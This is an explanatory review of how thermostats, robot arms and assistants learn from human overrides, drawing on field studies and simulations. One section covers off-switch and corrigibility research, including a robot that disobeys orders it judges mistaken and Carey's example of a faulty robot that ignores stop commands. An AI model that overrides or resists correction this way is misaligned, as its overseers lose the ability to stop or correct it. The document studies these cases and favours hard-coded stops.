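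A low β also doesn't show what is wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the list of reasons may be incomplete, or that the software may be wrong about how people act on their reasons. A resident with the valve theory would look erratic to software that took every entered temperature literally, even if the resident cared only about temperature.

### Wishes that change, conflict or adapt

All the models so far assume the person's wishes stay the same. Bobu and colleagues leave changes of mind to future work. A simple remedy is to give older overrides less weight, but this makes the software more sensitive to temporary changes. Suppose each day counts for 90% as much as the day after it. If a resident's wishes change for good, the days since the change will account for half of the total weight after about a week. But a guest's four-day stay will account for 34% by the time they leave.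 At 98%, the stay accounts for only 8%, but a lasting change takes about five weeks to reach half.

The models also assume a single user. For the Taiwanese family whose water heater alternated between 42°C and 50°C, they would represent the husband and wife as one person who either wanted about 46°C and was very erratic, or kept changing their mind. A heater set to 46°C might suit neither of them.

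Residents also differ in how readily they act. Suppose that one wants 20°C, the other wants 22°C, and the thermostat is set to 21°C, one degree from what each wants. If c is 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second, with σ = 0.5, the first overrides on 84% of occasions and the second on about 2%. Software that treated every override as coming from a single person would receive about 37 requests for a cooler room for every request for a warmer one, and would learn the preference of whoever found it easiest to object. Spencer and colleagues leave the case of supervisors with different thresholds to future work. Jeon and colleagues say that how to combine different people's preferences ethically is an open problem.

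A system may also influence the wishes it is trying to learn. Armstrong and Mindermann describe software that shows people manipulative advertisements and, when they buy the product, infers that they like it. They suggest judging such influence by how badly people's new behaviour serves the wishes they had before. But they admit that this test has no natural baseline, so a system that merely fails to correct someone's mistakes would also count as working against their wishes.

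Suppose a thermostat lowers the evening temperature from 21°C to 19.5°C over a winter, in steps too small to notice, and by March the resident no longer objects. The intervention model allows for several explanations. The resident may have come to like a cooler house, so the loss is smaller. They may still prefer 21°C but have given up correcting the schedule, which in effect raises c. Or they may have stopped paying attention. Software designed only to reduce overrides would treat these outcomes as equally good.

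Giving the resident a plain manual thermostat for a fortnight would help show whether their wishes had changed. If they went back to 21°C, their wishes had probably not changed. If they chose 19.5°C, they might have come to like it, or they might be copying the last number they saw. Even if they had come to like it, they might be pleased with the lower bills or annoyed that nobody had asked them, and someone would still have to decide whether the thermostat should follow their wishes from October or from March.

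## Experiments in which the person's goal is known

When software uses an override to infer what a resident wanted, usually nobody can check whether the inference is right. In an experiment, researchers can tell people what goal to pursue and check each inference against it. They can also count how often people intervene when nothing is wrong, which household records don't show. But participants are pursuing somebody else's goal, and they pay attention because the researchers asked them to.

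### Supervising a robot arm

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised a robot arm through 64 trials. In each trial, the arm picked up a coloured shape and carried it towards a board, and the person had to make sure the shape went into the hole of the same colour. They could take hold of the arm at any moment and guide it elsewhere. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that its successes would earn them a bonus. In fact, the robot followed fixed plans, and everyone received the full bonus.

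The researchers had planned every movement, so they knew where the arm would have ended up if nobody had touched it. For half of the participants, the robot was unreliable and was heading for the right hole in 25% of trials, while for the others it was reliable and did so in 75%.

The researchers report that people let 2.8% of the reliable robot's failures pass, compared with 11.3% of the unreliable robot's. They had expected the opposite, that people would trust the reliable robot and overlook more of its mistakes. They also report that people corrected 9.8% of the reliable robot's successes, compared with 2.0% of the unreliable robot's.

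These rates do not match the correction counts in the same study. The 30 people with the unreliable robot faced 1,440 planned failures and 480 planned successes. If they had missed 11.3% of the failures and corrected 2.0% of the successes, they would have made about 1,287 corrections, but the study lists 1,411. For the reliable robot, the rates imply about 608 corrections, and the study lists 539.

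Swapped labels would explain this. The study also reports that failures made up 4.1% of uncorrected trials for the unreliable robot and 7.1% for the reliable one. These figures fit the counts if they are instead the shares of failures that people missed. The 11.3% and 2.8% would then be the shares of uncorrected trials that were failures, which are 11.6% and 2.5% when calculated from the counts. The table uses this reading.

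| | Unreliable robot | Reliable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people missed | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Successes that people corrected | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a correction | 15 | 14 |
| Corrections that were unnecessary | 2% | 17% |

If this is right, the researchers' original expectation was correct, although the difference in missed failures had largely gone once they left out the first eight trials. (The 9.8% would be the average share of each person's corrections that were unnecessary. It can be lower than 17% if a few people made most of the unnecessary ones.)

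With a likelihood ratio of about 15, one of these corrections is probably much stronger evidence of a fault than a thermostat override, because the goal was clear, nobody else was adjusting the arm, and the participants had nothing else to do. Even so, a sixth of the reliable robot's corrections were unnecessary, because people had three times as many successes to correct by mistake. Corrections become a less reliable sign of faults as a system improves. At the same rates, a robot that succeeded in 99% of trials would receive about 87% of its corrections while working correctly.

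People also stepped in earlier with the reliable robot, as long as its movements did not disguise where it was going. They did so with about 14% to 16% of the planned path remaining, compared with 4% to 5% for the unreliable robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the reliable robot to a higher standard and gave the other the benefit of the doubt. If so, the owner of an expensive new thermostat might override a small error sooner than the owner of a device known to be erratic. The evidence is weaker than the number of corrections suggests, because each combination of reliability and movement style had only ten participants.

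### Working out the goal from a correction

Wang later tested whether software could use such corrections to work out where the shape belonged. The records by then held 3,585 corrections by 120 people, twice as many people as the 2025 study reports. Wang used only the 876 corrections made during the first 90% of the planned movement, so the results leave out the many people who waited until the last moment.

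The method turns each correction into comparisons. Suppose the arm is carrying a red square towards the blue hole, and someone pulls it to the red hole. The software can compare the person's movement with the one the arm would have made from the same point. One version compares the whole movements and assumes the person's was better on average. Another divides each movement into 30 steps and assumes the person's was better at every step.

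There is only one movement before the intervention, so the software compares each moment with the next. It does this under each of Wang's two assumptions about that period, either steady worsening or a peak followed by a decline. Under the second assumption, it also has to estimate when the peak came.

From these comparisons, the software learns a value V for each moment, assuming that

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((V(a) − V(b)) / σ)

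Φ is the same S-shaped curve as in the intervention model, and σ is 0.1. The software therefore predicts that when one moment is worth 0.1 more than another, people will prefer it 84% of the time.

The software estimates the goal by testing points one centimetre apart over an area of 40 by 60 cm. For each point, it calculates how well the comparisons would fit if the shape belonged there, then converts the results into probabilities. Wang measured the error as a divergence, the sum of q × ln(q / p) over all the points, where p is the software's probability for a point and q is the correct probability. The value of q is highest at the true hole and falls over a few centimetres. The divergence is 0 if p equals q at every point.

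The step-by-step comparison scored 0.073, which means it gave the right area roughly 93% of the probability it should have had. The whole-movement comparison scored 0.703 and gave the right area only about half of that probability. Averaging over a whole movement can hide the part that matters, and it provides one comparison per correction instead of 30. The run-up to the intervention was also informative on its own, scoring 0.159 in the version where behaviour steadily gets worse.

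These scores depended on knowing the true goal behind each correction. Wang trained the software on corrections labelled with that goal, then tested it on other corrections. A thermostat maker has no such labels, because nobody has recorded what each resident really wanted.

Estimating the goal was also easy, since people usually let go of the arm very close to the right hole. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) found that when the software had data on where people let go, adding data on when they stepped in did not improve its estimate of the goal. Timing helped only at the start of a correction, when the software had data only on where the person took hold and which way they first pushed. Even that benefit disappeared when the researchers included corrections from the last tenth of the movement.

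The temperature a resident enters is a bit like the place where someone lets go of the arm. It usually shows what they want, but a resident who believes the valve theory deliberately enters a temperature beyond the one they want.

A correction can be poor even when the goal is clear. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of controlling robots remotely supervised three simulated tasks, in about 2,000 attempts. They tended to take over when the robot's progress stalled, but their actions were better than what the robot was about to do in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The lower figure is close to chance. People can notice a real problem without knowing how to fix it, as when a resident turns up the heating because of a draught.

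### Predicting when people will step in

Wang also had the software predict, at each moment before an intervention, how many seconds remained until the person stepped in. The version that assumed steadily worsening behaviour had the lowest average error, at 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for the main alternatives. For scale, people in the 2025 study typically stepped in about 14 seconds after the arm began to move.

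Predicting these corrections was easier than predicting a thermostat override. Every movement in the test ended in a correction, so the software only had to predict when someone would step in, not whether they would. It also knew the person's true goal. Wang compared the models with one another, but not with a simple guess based on how long the arm had been moving.

Wang shuffled the values from the ten seconds before each prediction to check whether the order of events mattered. Predictions got worse for five of the six models, all except the one trained only on what people did after stepping in. Wang takes this as evidence that people respond to how the robot's behaviour develops over time. But shuffling also hides which value is the latest, so people may have been reacting mainly to what the arm was doing at that moment. Shuffling all but the latest value would help to settle this.

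People seem to react to more than one aspect of a robot's behaviour. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, a model that used seven features of a robot arm's motion predicted corrections better than one that used only how efficiently the arm was approaching the goal. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved most of the predictions, so the way the arm moved apparently mattered more than how far it still had to go.

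Most of Wang's models worked about as well on people whose corrections they had not been trained on. This is encouraging for a manufacturer that wants to learn from some households and apply the results to others. But the participants all had the same task and differed only in how they intervened, whereas households also differ in what they want.

### Extending one correction to later moments

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) presents a way to use a person's correction at one moment to train a system for other moments too, developed for simulated cars and robot arms. Once a second, the software shows a supervisor where the car will go in the next second if no one intervenes. If that path leads to a crash, the supervisor takes over. The software then records the supervisor's action as better than its own at that moment and at the next few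 positions on the predicted path, which the car never reached.

This assumes the same correction would have been right at those positions. If a car is approaching a parked van, steering slightly left may be enough now, but half a second later the driver might have to brake.

Cai and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that the gap between the software's performance and the supervisor's is at most of the order of

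√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

The term ε is the error that remains after the software has learned from its recorded comparisons. δ_pref is how far those comparisons differ from what the supervisor would have done. δ_dist is how far the recorded situations differ from those that arise when the software drives alone. Extending each correction over more steps makes δ_dist smaller but δ_pref larger. In the driving test, four steps, or 0.4 seconds, worked best, and using many more made the results worse.

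After 12 minutes of training with a human supervisor, a car using the method completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best competing method. Cai and colleagues assume that the supervisor always knows the best action and performs it accurately, but *Q-OIL* gives some reason to doubt this.

A thermostat could use the same idea. If the room has cooled to 19.5°C and a resident asks for 21°C, the software could infer that they would also have asked for 21°C if it had let the room cool to 19°C or 18.5°C. That inference is reasonable for the next hour, but by midnight the resident may be in bed and prefer 18°C. House temperatures change slowly, so the inference probably holds for much longer than 0.4 seconds, but a designer would have to use household records to find out how long.

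### Simulated residents

Researchers can also program a goal into a simulated resident and test a system over thousands of evenings without making a real person uncomfortable. But the results depend on the designers' assumptions about how residents behave, and the simulation cannot show whether real people behave that way.

In Liang, Say and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency*, the simulated resident wants a room at 22°C, and the software has to learn this from overrides. Every quarter of an hour, if someone is home and the system isn't bringing the room closer to 22°C, the chance of an override is

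p = min(((T − 22) / 3)², p_max)

T is the room temperature and p_max is an upper limit, which was 100% during training. A room that is 1°C too cold therefore has an 11% chance of an override each quarter of an hour, and at 3°C too cold an override is certain. The software is penalised for overrides and for the cost of electricity. It gets a small reward whenever someone is home and leaves the settings alone, so not overriding counts as mild approval.

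Because the researchers knew the goal, they could measure how far the system fell short of it. While someone was home, the room was 1.8°C from the ideal on average, and more than 3°C away 10% of the time. A plain thermostat that held 22°C whenever someone was home was 0.5°C from the ideal on average, and more than 3°C away 3% of the time. The software was also meant to save money, and its results include versions that put little weight on comfort, so these figures don't show that it failed to learn the preference.

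Liang and colleagues then made the residents less responsive by lowering p_max in stages to 50%. The system's total cost, its own measure of performance, fell slightly because the residents overrode it less often, although the temperatures hardly changed in most of the tests.

Even these less responsive simulated residents override much more readily than many real ones. If the heating stays off in a room that is 1°C too cold, the formula gives an 85% chance of at least one override within four hours. The diarist's house stayed 6°F (3.3°C) too cold for two days, and a simulated resident there with p_max at 50% would have had a 94% chance of overriding within the first hour.

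Suman, Etemad and Rivest (2021) asked in *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior* whether a learning home could change its residents' behavior. Their simulated residents rest, watch television and exercise, and adjust the temperature and humidity to stay comfortable. The home loses a point each time a resident makes an adjustment. The researchers first trained the home for an average resident, A, and then tried it with three others.

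| Resident | Steps spent adjusting, without and with the system | Resident's total reward, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|
| A (average) | 21, 11 | 253, 260 |
| B (slightly different preferences) | 13, 8 | 255, 256 |
| C (different preferences and rewards) | 26, 36 | 264, 197 |
| D (similar preferences, different rewards) | 22, 26 | 255, 201 |

The system helped A and B but made things worse for C and D. (The article's text says at one point that D improved, but according to its figures, D got worse.) C also began to abandon activities halfway through and switch to others. If a real person did this to escape an uncomfortable room, it would be a workaround.

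The switching follows closely from how Suman and colleagues designed the residents. They gave C and D a narrower comfort range and an extra reward for leaving an activity when conditions were uncomfortable. C also produced more body heat at rest than during exercise, almost the reverse of A, so a home trained on A would probably get C's needs badly wrong. D's body heat was more realistic, and D still did worse with the system, so C's odd metabolism cannot be the whole explanation. Residents in the simulation also couldn't open a window or put on a jumper, as a real person might have done.

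When two residents shared the home, some pairs arranged their activities so that their preferred conditions stayed similar. A log from such a home would contain fewer adjustments, but no record that either resident had rearranged their day.

More recent simulations use language models to play the residents. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), three language models each played 50 Californians who talk to a home assistant that controls thermostats, fans and blinds. Each character came in four versions. Two put comfort first, and two wanted the air conditioning to run as briefly as possible. Within each pair, one version volunteered their preferences and the other waited for the assistant to ask. A program checked whether the assistant had met the character's stated priority.

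The assistant met the comfort-first priority more often than the energy-saving one, whichever model played the resident. The gap was 37 to 45 percentage points when it prepared the home for someone's arrival, and 53 to 81 points when it kept a bedroom comfortable. The assistant may neglect people who want to save energy, or a short running time may be harder to achieve in a hot room. Each priority had its own test, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

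Zhu and colleagues point out that agreement among the three models does not measure how far they are from real users, since all three may share the same stereotypes. In another of the study's simulations, on healthcare in India, all 212 characters who gave complete answers about their medicines counted as not taking them properly. A real group of 212 patients is very unlikely to be so uniform.

Simulated residents can still expose faults that don't depend on fine details of human behaviour. In a similar test, a car assistant met travel preferences 18 to 44 percentage points more often for characters who volunteered them when cancelling a stop than for those who waited to be asked. Language models may state preferences more clearly than real people do, but an assistant that doesn't ask them about their preferences probably won't ask real people either.

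## How a system should respond to a correction

When a resident turns the heating up from 18°C to 21°C (64°F to 70°F) at ten in the evening, the software has to decide whether to heat the room to 21°C now and whether to do anything differently tomorrow. The right answers can differ. If the resident has a fever, a good thermostat would warm the room at once and leave the schedule alone. The Californian Nest owner whose pregnant daughter came to stay objected to what the software did after he turned the temperature down, not to how it responded that evening.

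### Whether to comply now

AI safety researchers have mostly studied the first decision in a starker form, by asking when a robot would let a person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering a single action. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or reject it. It aims to benefit the person but is uncertain how much the person would value the action.

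Suppose, with invented numbers, that the action is worth +3 to the person with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth, on average,

0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2

and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows what they want will allow the action when it is worth +3 and stop it when it is worth −4. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, much more than acting at once, even though the action was probably a good one.

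Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting for their decision is never the worse choice, however confident the robot is. Waiting is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. This is because the person's decision carries information about what they want. A lightning strike can also switch a robot off, but it carries no such information, so the robot gains nothing by leaving itself exposed to lightning.

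Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 3 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 4 × e = 1.8 − 3.4e

which beats acting at once as long as e is below about 0.47. In this example, it is worth waiting for someone who does only slightly better than a coin toss. That changes as the robot becomes more confident. The table keeps the same two payoffs and varies the probability that the action is good.

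| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Waiting is better if the person errs less often than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 47% |
| 80% | 1.6 | 25% |
| 95% | 2.65 | 7% |
| 99% | 2.93 | 1.3% |

A robot that is certain about what to do has no reason to defer to a person who sometimes makes mistakes. This is sometimes reasonable. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let its passenger switch it off. But if the certainty is unjustified, the robot will ignore people who are right. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for people who are not fully rational, and warns against machine learning models that fail to represent their own uncertainty. A thermostat schedule that stores one temperature for each hour, with no measure of confidence, is such a model.

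Designers can't fix this by making the software as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. For example, a thermostat that asked permission before every change would always defer to its users but wouldn't save them any effort.

The game also assumes that answering doesn't bother the person. In the example, waiting for a person who never errs gains 1.6 over acting at once, so asking would not be worthwhile if the question annoyed them by more than that. People may also answer carelessly. If a person allowed 97% of good actions and 86.4% of bad ones, roughly as people did with ordinary and dangerous commands in Anthropic's data, waiting would be worth only about 0.36.

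An override is probably better evidence than an approval of this kind, because the resident acts without a prompt after the thermostat has changed the temperature. They must have noticed something and disliked it enough to get up or reach for a phone. A mistaken override also usually wastes no more than an evening's heating. A thermostat should therefore nearly always comply at once. The main exceptions are limits that prevent expensive damage, such as a minimum temperature that stops pipes from freezing.

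### When disobeying might serve the person better

Complying can still leave the person worse off. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that follows every order with one that estimates what the person wants from all the orders so far, then does whatever seems best. They prove that if the person's orders are sometimes mistaken and the robot's model of the person is correct, the best possible robot of the second kind does better on average.

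Suppose a resident always wants 21°C but sets the dial carelessly, typically missing by 1°C in either direction. A thermostat that obeys each setting will typically be off by 1°C, and one that averages the settings from nine evenings by a third of a degree (1/√9). The more careless the resident, the more accuracy a thermostat could eventually gain by averaging. But careless settings also provide less information about the preferred temperature, so the thermostat takes longer to learn it, as Milli and colleagues found in simulations.

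The robot must sometimes disobey to gain anything, and this is dangerous when its model is wrong. In the simulations, robots whose models left out some of the things the person cared about obeyed less often than they should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra considerations erred towards obedience and still did better than the obedient robot. For example, if the resident with a fever asks for 24°C and the software has no concept of illness, it may treat the setting as a slip and hold the room at 21°C when the resident most needs it to obey.

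Milli and colleagues suggest a test for whether a robot's model of a person is missing something relevant. The robot obeys its first ten orders, and for each one it also works out what it would have done if that order were its only evidence about the person. If the model includes everything relevant, this action should nearly always match the order. If the two often differ, the model is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying.

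A system can test whether any preference it is able to represent would explain a correction. This test worked in simulations where each action had many features, but it would not help a thermostat that represents only temperature. Any setting is exactly right for somebody who prefers that temperature, so the software would pass the test even if the resident was turning the heating off because the fan woke the baby.

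*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a more basic fault. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value the risky action has and can give the robot orders. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates that the −50 outcome is worth +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person says.

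The disaster happens in 5% of cases (half of 10%) and lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9 (0.95 × 2), so the person is better off not using the robot. Giving the person a stop command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the same error makes obeying look like a mistake. If the stop command is hard-coded, the person can order the safe action and stop any robot that does something else. This yields 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average.

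Carey argues that the ability to stop a system should depend on one small, verified part, not on the whole model of human preferences being right. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) presents Milli and Carey as two sides of a debate, but their practical advice is similar. Milli and colleagues also want robots to err on the side of obedience until their models improve.

A hard-coded stop doesn't work if the robot avoids the situation in which the person could stop it, as the faulty robot does in another of Carey's games. Giving the robot a large reward for stopping doesn't solve this, because a robot that works properly will then stop too. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction across the environments it considers. It proposes separate objectives in a strict order, so that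 the system considers its task only after it has satisfied the safety objectives.

The household version is simple to build. The dial controls the boiler directly, and the learning software receives the new setting only as information.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that waiting for the person's decision is not always the robot's best choice, even when the person is perfectly rational. In the paper's example, an assistant has code that will delete a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

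| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant waits only with the new code and runs the old code without asking, since the old code's worst outcome is a harmless failure. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

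Instead of disobeying, the assistant could tell the user which code it has. The user could then allow only the two combinations that work, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. They also show that giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often, so partial measures are less reliable.

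A household thermostat often lacks information that the resident has. It may have data on the electricity price until seven o'clock, while only the resident knows that the baby has just fallen asleep. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions that together guarantee that a preference-learning system will shut down when it should, and one is that the system has access to what the person has observed. No thermostat meets that condition, but it can share its own information with the resident by complying with the override and showing on the same screen that heating will cost three times as much until seven.

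### Learning from every adjustment

Once the thermostat has complied, it still has to determine what to change, if anything. The main designs differ in how much they require of the resident.

| Design | What happens after an override | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Learn every adjustment | The software updates the schedule | A guest or a fever becomes a habit |
| Hold temporarily | The new setting lasts for a fixed time | The resident may have to repeat it every day |
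| Flag exceptions | The software learns unless the resident says not to | People forget, or don't yet know |
| Ask after repeats | The software proposes a change once a pattern appears | It interrupts people |
| Suggest and wait | Nothing changes until the resident accepts a new schedule | People may ignore the suggestion |

The idea of learning from every adjustment is older than the Nest. Mozer, a computer scientist, fitted a house in Colorado with software that controlled its heating and lighting, and describes about a decade of living with it in *The adaptive house*. He wanted a home that would program itself by observing the people in it. His slides, titled *adaptive house*, explain that the residents' own actions told the software which settings they wanted. The software then tried to minimise the long-run average of

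discomfort cost + energy cost

so it had a reason to save energy as well as to copy the residents. This is evidence that such a system can run in a real home for years, but the home belonged to the man who designed it, who knew better than almost anyone what it was doing. Yang and Newman take from his work the lesson that adaptive homes need to educate their occupants, so that people can respond sensibly when the system fails.

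Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014), the manufacturer's own account of its redesigned learning feature, explains that the Nest's software treats every adjustment as a preference for that time and day. It also treats a lack of adjustments as satisfaction, although it takes into account whether anyone is home. This approach came partly from trials before the first Nest went on sale, in which customers disliked it when the software chose temperatures they had never set. When the thermostat started with a ready-made schedule, people over-adjusted it and used more energy than if it had started blank.

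Nest Labs tested the new version for six weeks in late summer. It told all the participants that they were getting an improved feature, but half kept the old one. Participants with the new version adjusted the temperature 30.74 times on average, compared with 33.31 for the others, and edited their schedules 1.16 times instead of 1.69. The company presents these reductions of 8% and 31% as proof that the software had adapted better.

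Nest Labs' comparison is a better test than most because overriding was equally easy in both groups and both expected an improvement. But Nest Labs published no group sizes or margins of error, so chance could explain the 8% difference. People with the new version still adjusted the temperature about five times a week, which fits the view that many adjustments are part of ordinary use and that better learning won't remove them.

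The survey results are a reason to be cautious about relying on people's stated opinions. Among people who had the new version, 46% said they preferred it to the old one, but 36% of those who still had the old version also said they preferred the new one.

Nest Labs also simulated how much energy the new version would save. It used records from customers who had turned the learning off soon after installation, because other customers' adjustments might have been reactions to the schedule the software had made. The same problem arises whenever the thermostat is learning. A resident who turns the heating down to 19°C because the software has just set it to 23°C may be overcompensating and want 21°C.

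### Exceptions and temporary holds

Yang and Newman proposed exception flagging, a way to mark changes that the software should not learn. They expected it to be easy to program but hard to design well. Someone who turns the heating up for a guest may not know how long the guest will stay. It might be easier to identify exceptions afterwards, but it isn't clear when to ask people to review them. Asking residents to regularly check the software's decisions would not work well either, because most are invisible and few people care enough about a thermostat to inspect it.

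They also suggest explaining the software in small pieces during tasks people are already doing. For instance, when someone turns the dial, the screen could display a message that the thermostat will save 21°C for weekday evenings, with a button to prevent this.

*It is too Hot* (Alan, Shann and colleagues, 2016) reports a British field study that tested something close to exception flagging. The researchers gave 30 households a heating system controlled from a tablet and a simulated electricity price that changed every half hour, between 5p and 35p. Each household received £100, paid for its heating from that, and kept what was left after four weeks. The researchers assigned ten households to each of three designs.

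In the manual design, residents used sliders to choose a temperature for each price level. The other two designs learned those temperatures from the residents' adjustments. With *direct learning*, pressing the plus button only gave the software more evidence, and the thermostat then heated to the temperature the software estimated was best. With *indirect learning*, the thermostat heated to the temperature the resident had entered for an hour, and then the software took over again. All three designs also had a boost button that turned the heating on for an hour, and the software did not learn from its use.

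Direct learning resembles the robot in Milli and colleagues' study that infers what people want instead of obeying them. The software treated each press as noisy evidence of what residents wanted, so they sometimes had to press several times to move the setpoint by half a degree. One resident thought it took about four presses and assumed that the thermostat was counting in tenths of a degree.

| Average per household over four weeks | Manual | Direct learning | Indirect learning |
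|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint changes on the home page | 36.7 | 13.3 | 18.5 |
| Setpoint changes on the settings page | none available | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Schedule changes | 18.2 | 47.8 | 21.8 |
| Boosts | 17.5 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| Total | 72.4 | 74.8 | 57.0 |

Households with the direct learning design made almost two-thirds fewer setpoint changes on the home page than those with the manual design. But they changed their schedules much more often, and their total number of interventions was slightly higher. Households within each group varied so much that none of the differences between the designs was statistically significant. The table is therefore weak evidence about which design is best, but it shows that counting only one kind of intervention can miss most of the changes people make.

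People used the boost button mostly as intended, for a cold morning or another exception. Some also pressed it when electricity was cheap. "Yes, put the heating on, boost it!" one woman recalled thinking when the price fell to 5p. The software was designed to learn preferences like this, but the button hid them by treating each boost as an exception. Any button for exceptions will hide some lasting preferences, though that seems a smaller problem than the system learning a routine from a guest's visit.

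Temporary holds followed people's instructions more faithfully, but gave them less idea of what the thermostat was learning. Several people in the indirect group thought it was learning the times of day when they changed the temperature, although it was learning only how they responded to prices. This misunderstanding was less common with direct learning, where people saw the software's estimate move as they adjusted the temperature. Two of the people who misunderstood were doing PhDs in computer science.

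The software had a more basic limit too, because it considered only price. The antiques dealer once came home to a house that was much too hot, and guessed that the thermostat had learned to heat it whenever electricity was cheap. The same team later published a field experiment on a thermostat that learns heating preferences, by Shann, Alan and colleagues (2017), in *Save Money or Feel Cozy?*

### Asking before changing the schedule

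Software can also wait for the resident to agree before changing the schedule. ThermoCoach used motion sensors and Bluetooth tags to work out when people were at home, then emailed them three possible schedules alongside their current one. Each came with an estimated energy saving (5%, 7% or 10%) and a warning about comfort. Residents could accept a schedule with one click, edit it or ignore the email.

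In *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (2016), Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues interviewed people from 36 American homes that took part in a 12-week trial in the summer of 2014. All the homes had Nest thermostats. One group programmed them by hand, another used the automatic features, and a third programmed them by hand and also received the ThermoCoach email. The ThermoCoach group saved 4.7% more energy than the group that only programmed by hand and 12.4% more than the group that used the automatic features.

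ThermoCoach's schedules were designed to save energy, so those savings don't show that the schedules suited people better. People's responses to the suggestions are more informative. Eight of the 13 ThermoCoach homes adopted a new schedule, and four homes edited one first. Six had previously kept a single temperature all day, and all six adopted a schedule that let the house get warmer at times. Nine homes in the other groups also kept a single temperature, and none changed. The groups were small and unusually well educated, but the contrast suggests that many people had left their schedules alone out of habit rather than preference.

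The refusals are just as useful. One woman rejected a schedule that would have made the bedroom 4°F warmer at night because she was already having hot flashes. ThermoCoach suggested that another household, which kept rabbits, let the house reach 87°F while the people were out. If the schedules had been applied automatically, the first sign of the hot flashes would have been an override in the middle of the night, and the rabbits would have had no way to signal that they were too hot.

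People can accept a suggestion without understanding it. One participant, Liz, adopted a recommended schedule and thought it worked well. She sometimes saw the thermostat set to 83°F and turned it down each time, but she didn't realize that the setting came from the schedule she had chosen. She learned this in the final interview and said she would have liked an email pointing out that she kept overriding the schedule and suggesting a cooler setting. In another home, a technical error kept the new schedule from ever taking effect, and nobody noticed until the final interview there.

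Under Liz's idea, the system asks residents after repeated overrides and waits for their consent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that residents turn the temperature down at a particular hour on 5% of days if the schedule entry suits them and on 60% of days if it is wrong. Each override is then 12 times as likely if the entry is wrong. If the entry initially has a 10% chance of being wrong, one override raises that chance to 57%, and a second the next day raises it to 94%.

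A guest who stays for two days could cause an override on each day, so software that changed the schedule after two overrides would still change it wrongly in some homes. If the software instead asked after two overrides, a resident with a guest would only have to answer once, and the software could leave the schedule unchanged. *Reef* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach by recommending preferred temperatures as well as schedules.

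### When a temporary fix becomes the rule

Asking people to confirm a pattern can also go wrong if they keep saying yes out of convenience. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) describes a person whose AI agent books travel. The company's payment account is unavailable, so the person lets the agent use their own card this once and plans to claim the money back. The next time, the agent suggests the same card, and the person accepts because it is easy. After a few trips, the workaround has become routine, and the person is regularly lending money to their employer.

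*SPEAR* is a position paper, so this is an argument, not a finding, but the same thing could easily happen at home. Suppose a window breaks in January and the resident sets the heating to 23°C for the three weeks before it is repaired. The software then has three weeks of consistent evidence that the resident prefers 23°C, when they only chose that setting because of the broken window.

Long and Chilton recommend that people should be able to see and edit what an agent has stored, and that the agent should ask whether to keep an arrangement once the reason for it has gone. Their example is "The company account is available again. Switch back?" An agent can check whether a payment account works, but a thermostat can't detect that someone has repaired a window. It could date each learned change and ask about it a month later, or when the resident first turns the heating back down.

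### What language-model assistants remember

Home assistants built on large language models can take corrections in words, which removes some of these difficulties. A resident can say "make it warmer, but only tonight," which states both the exception and its duration. The assistant still has to store the request as a temporary exception rather than a lasting preference.

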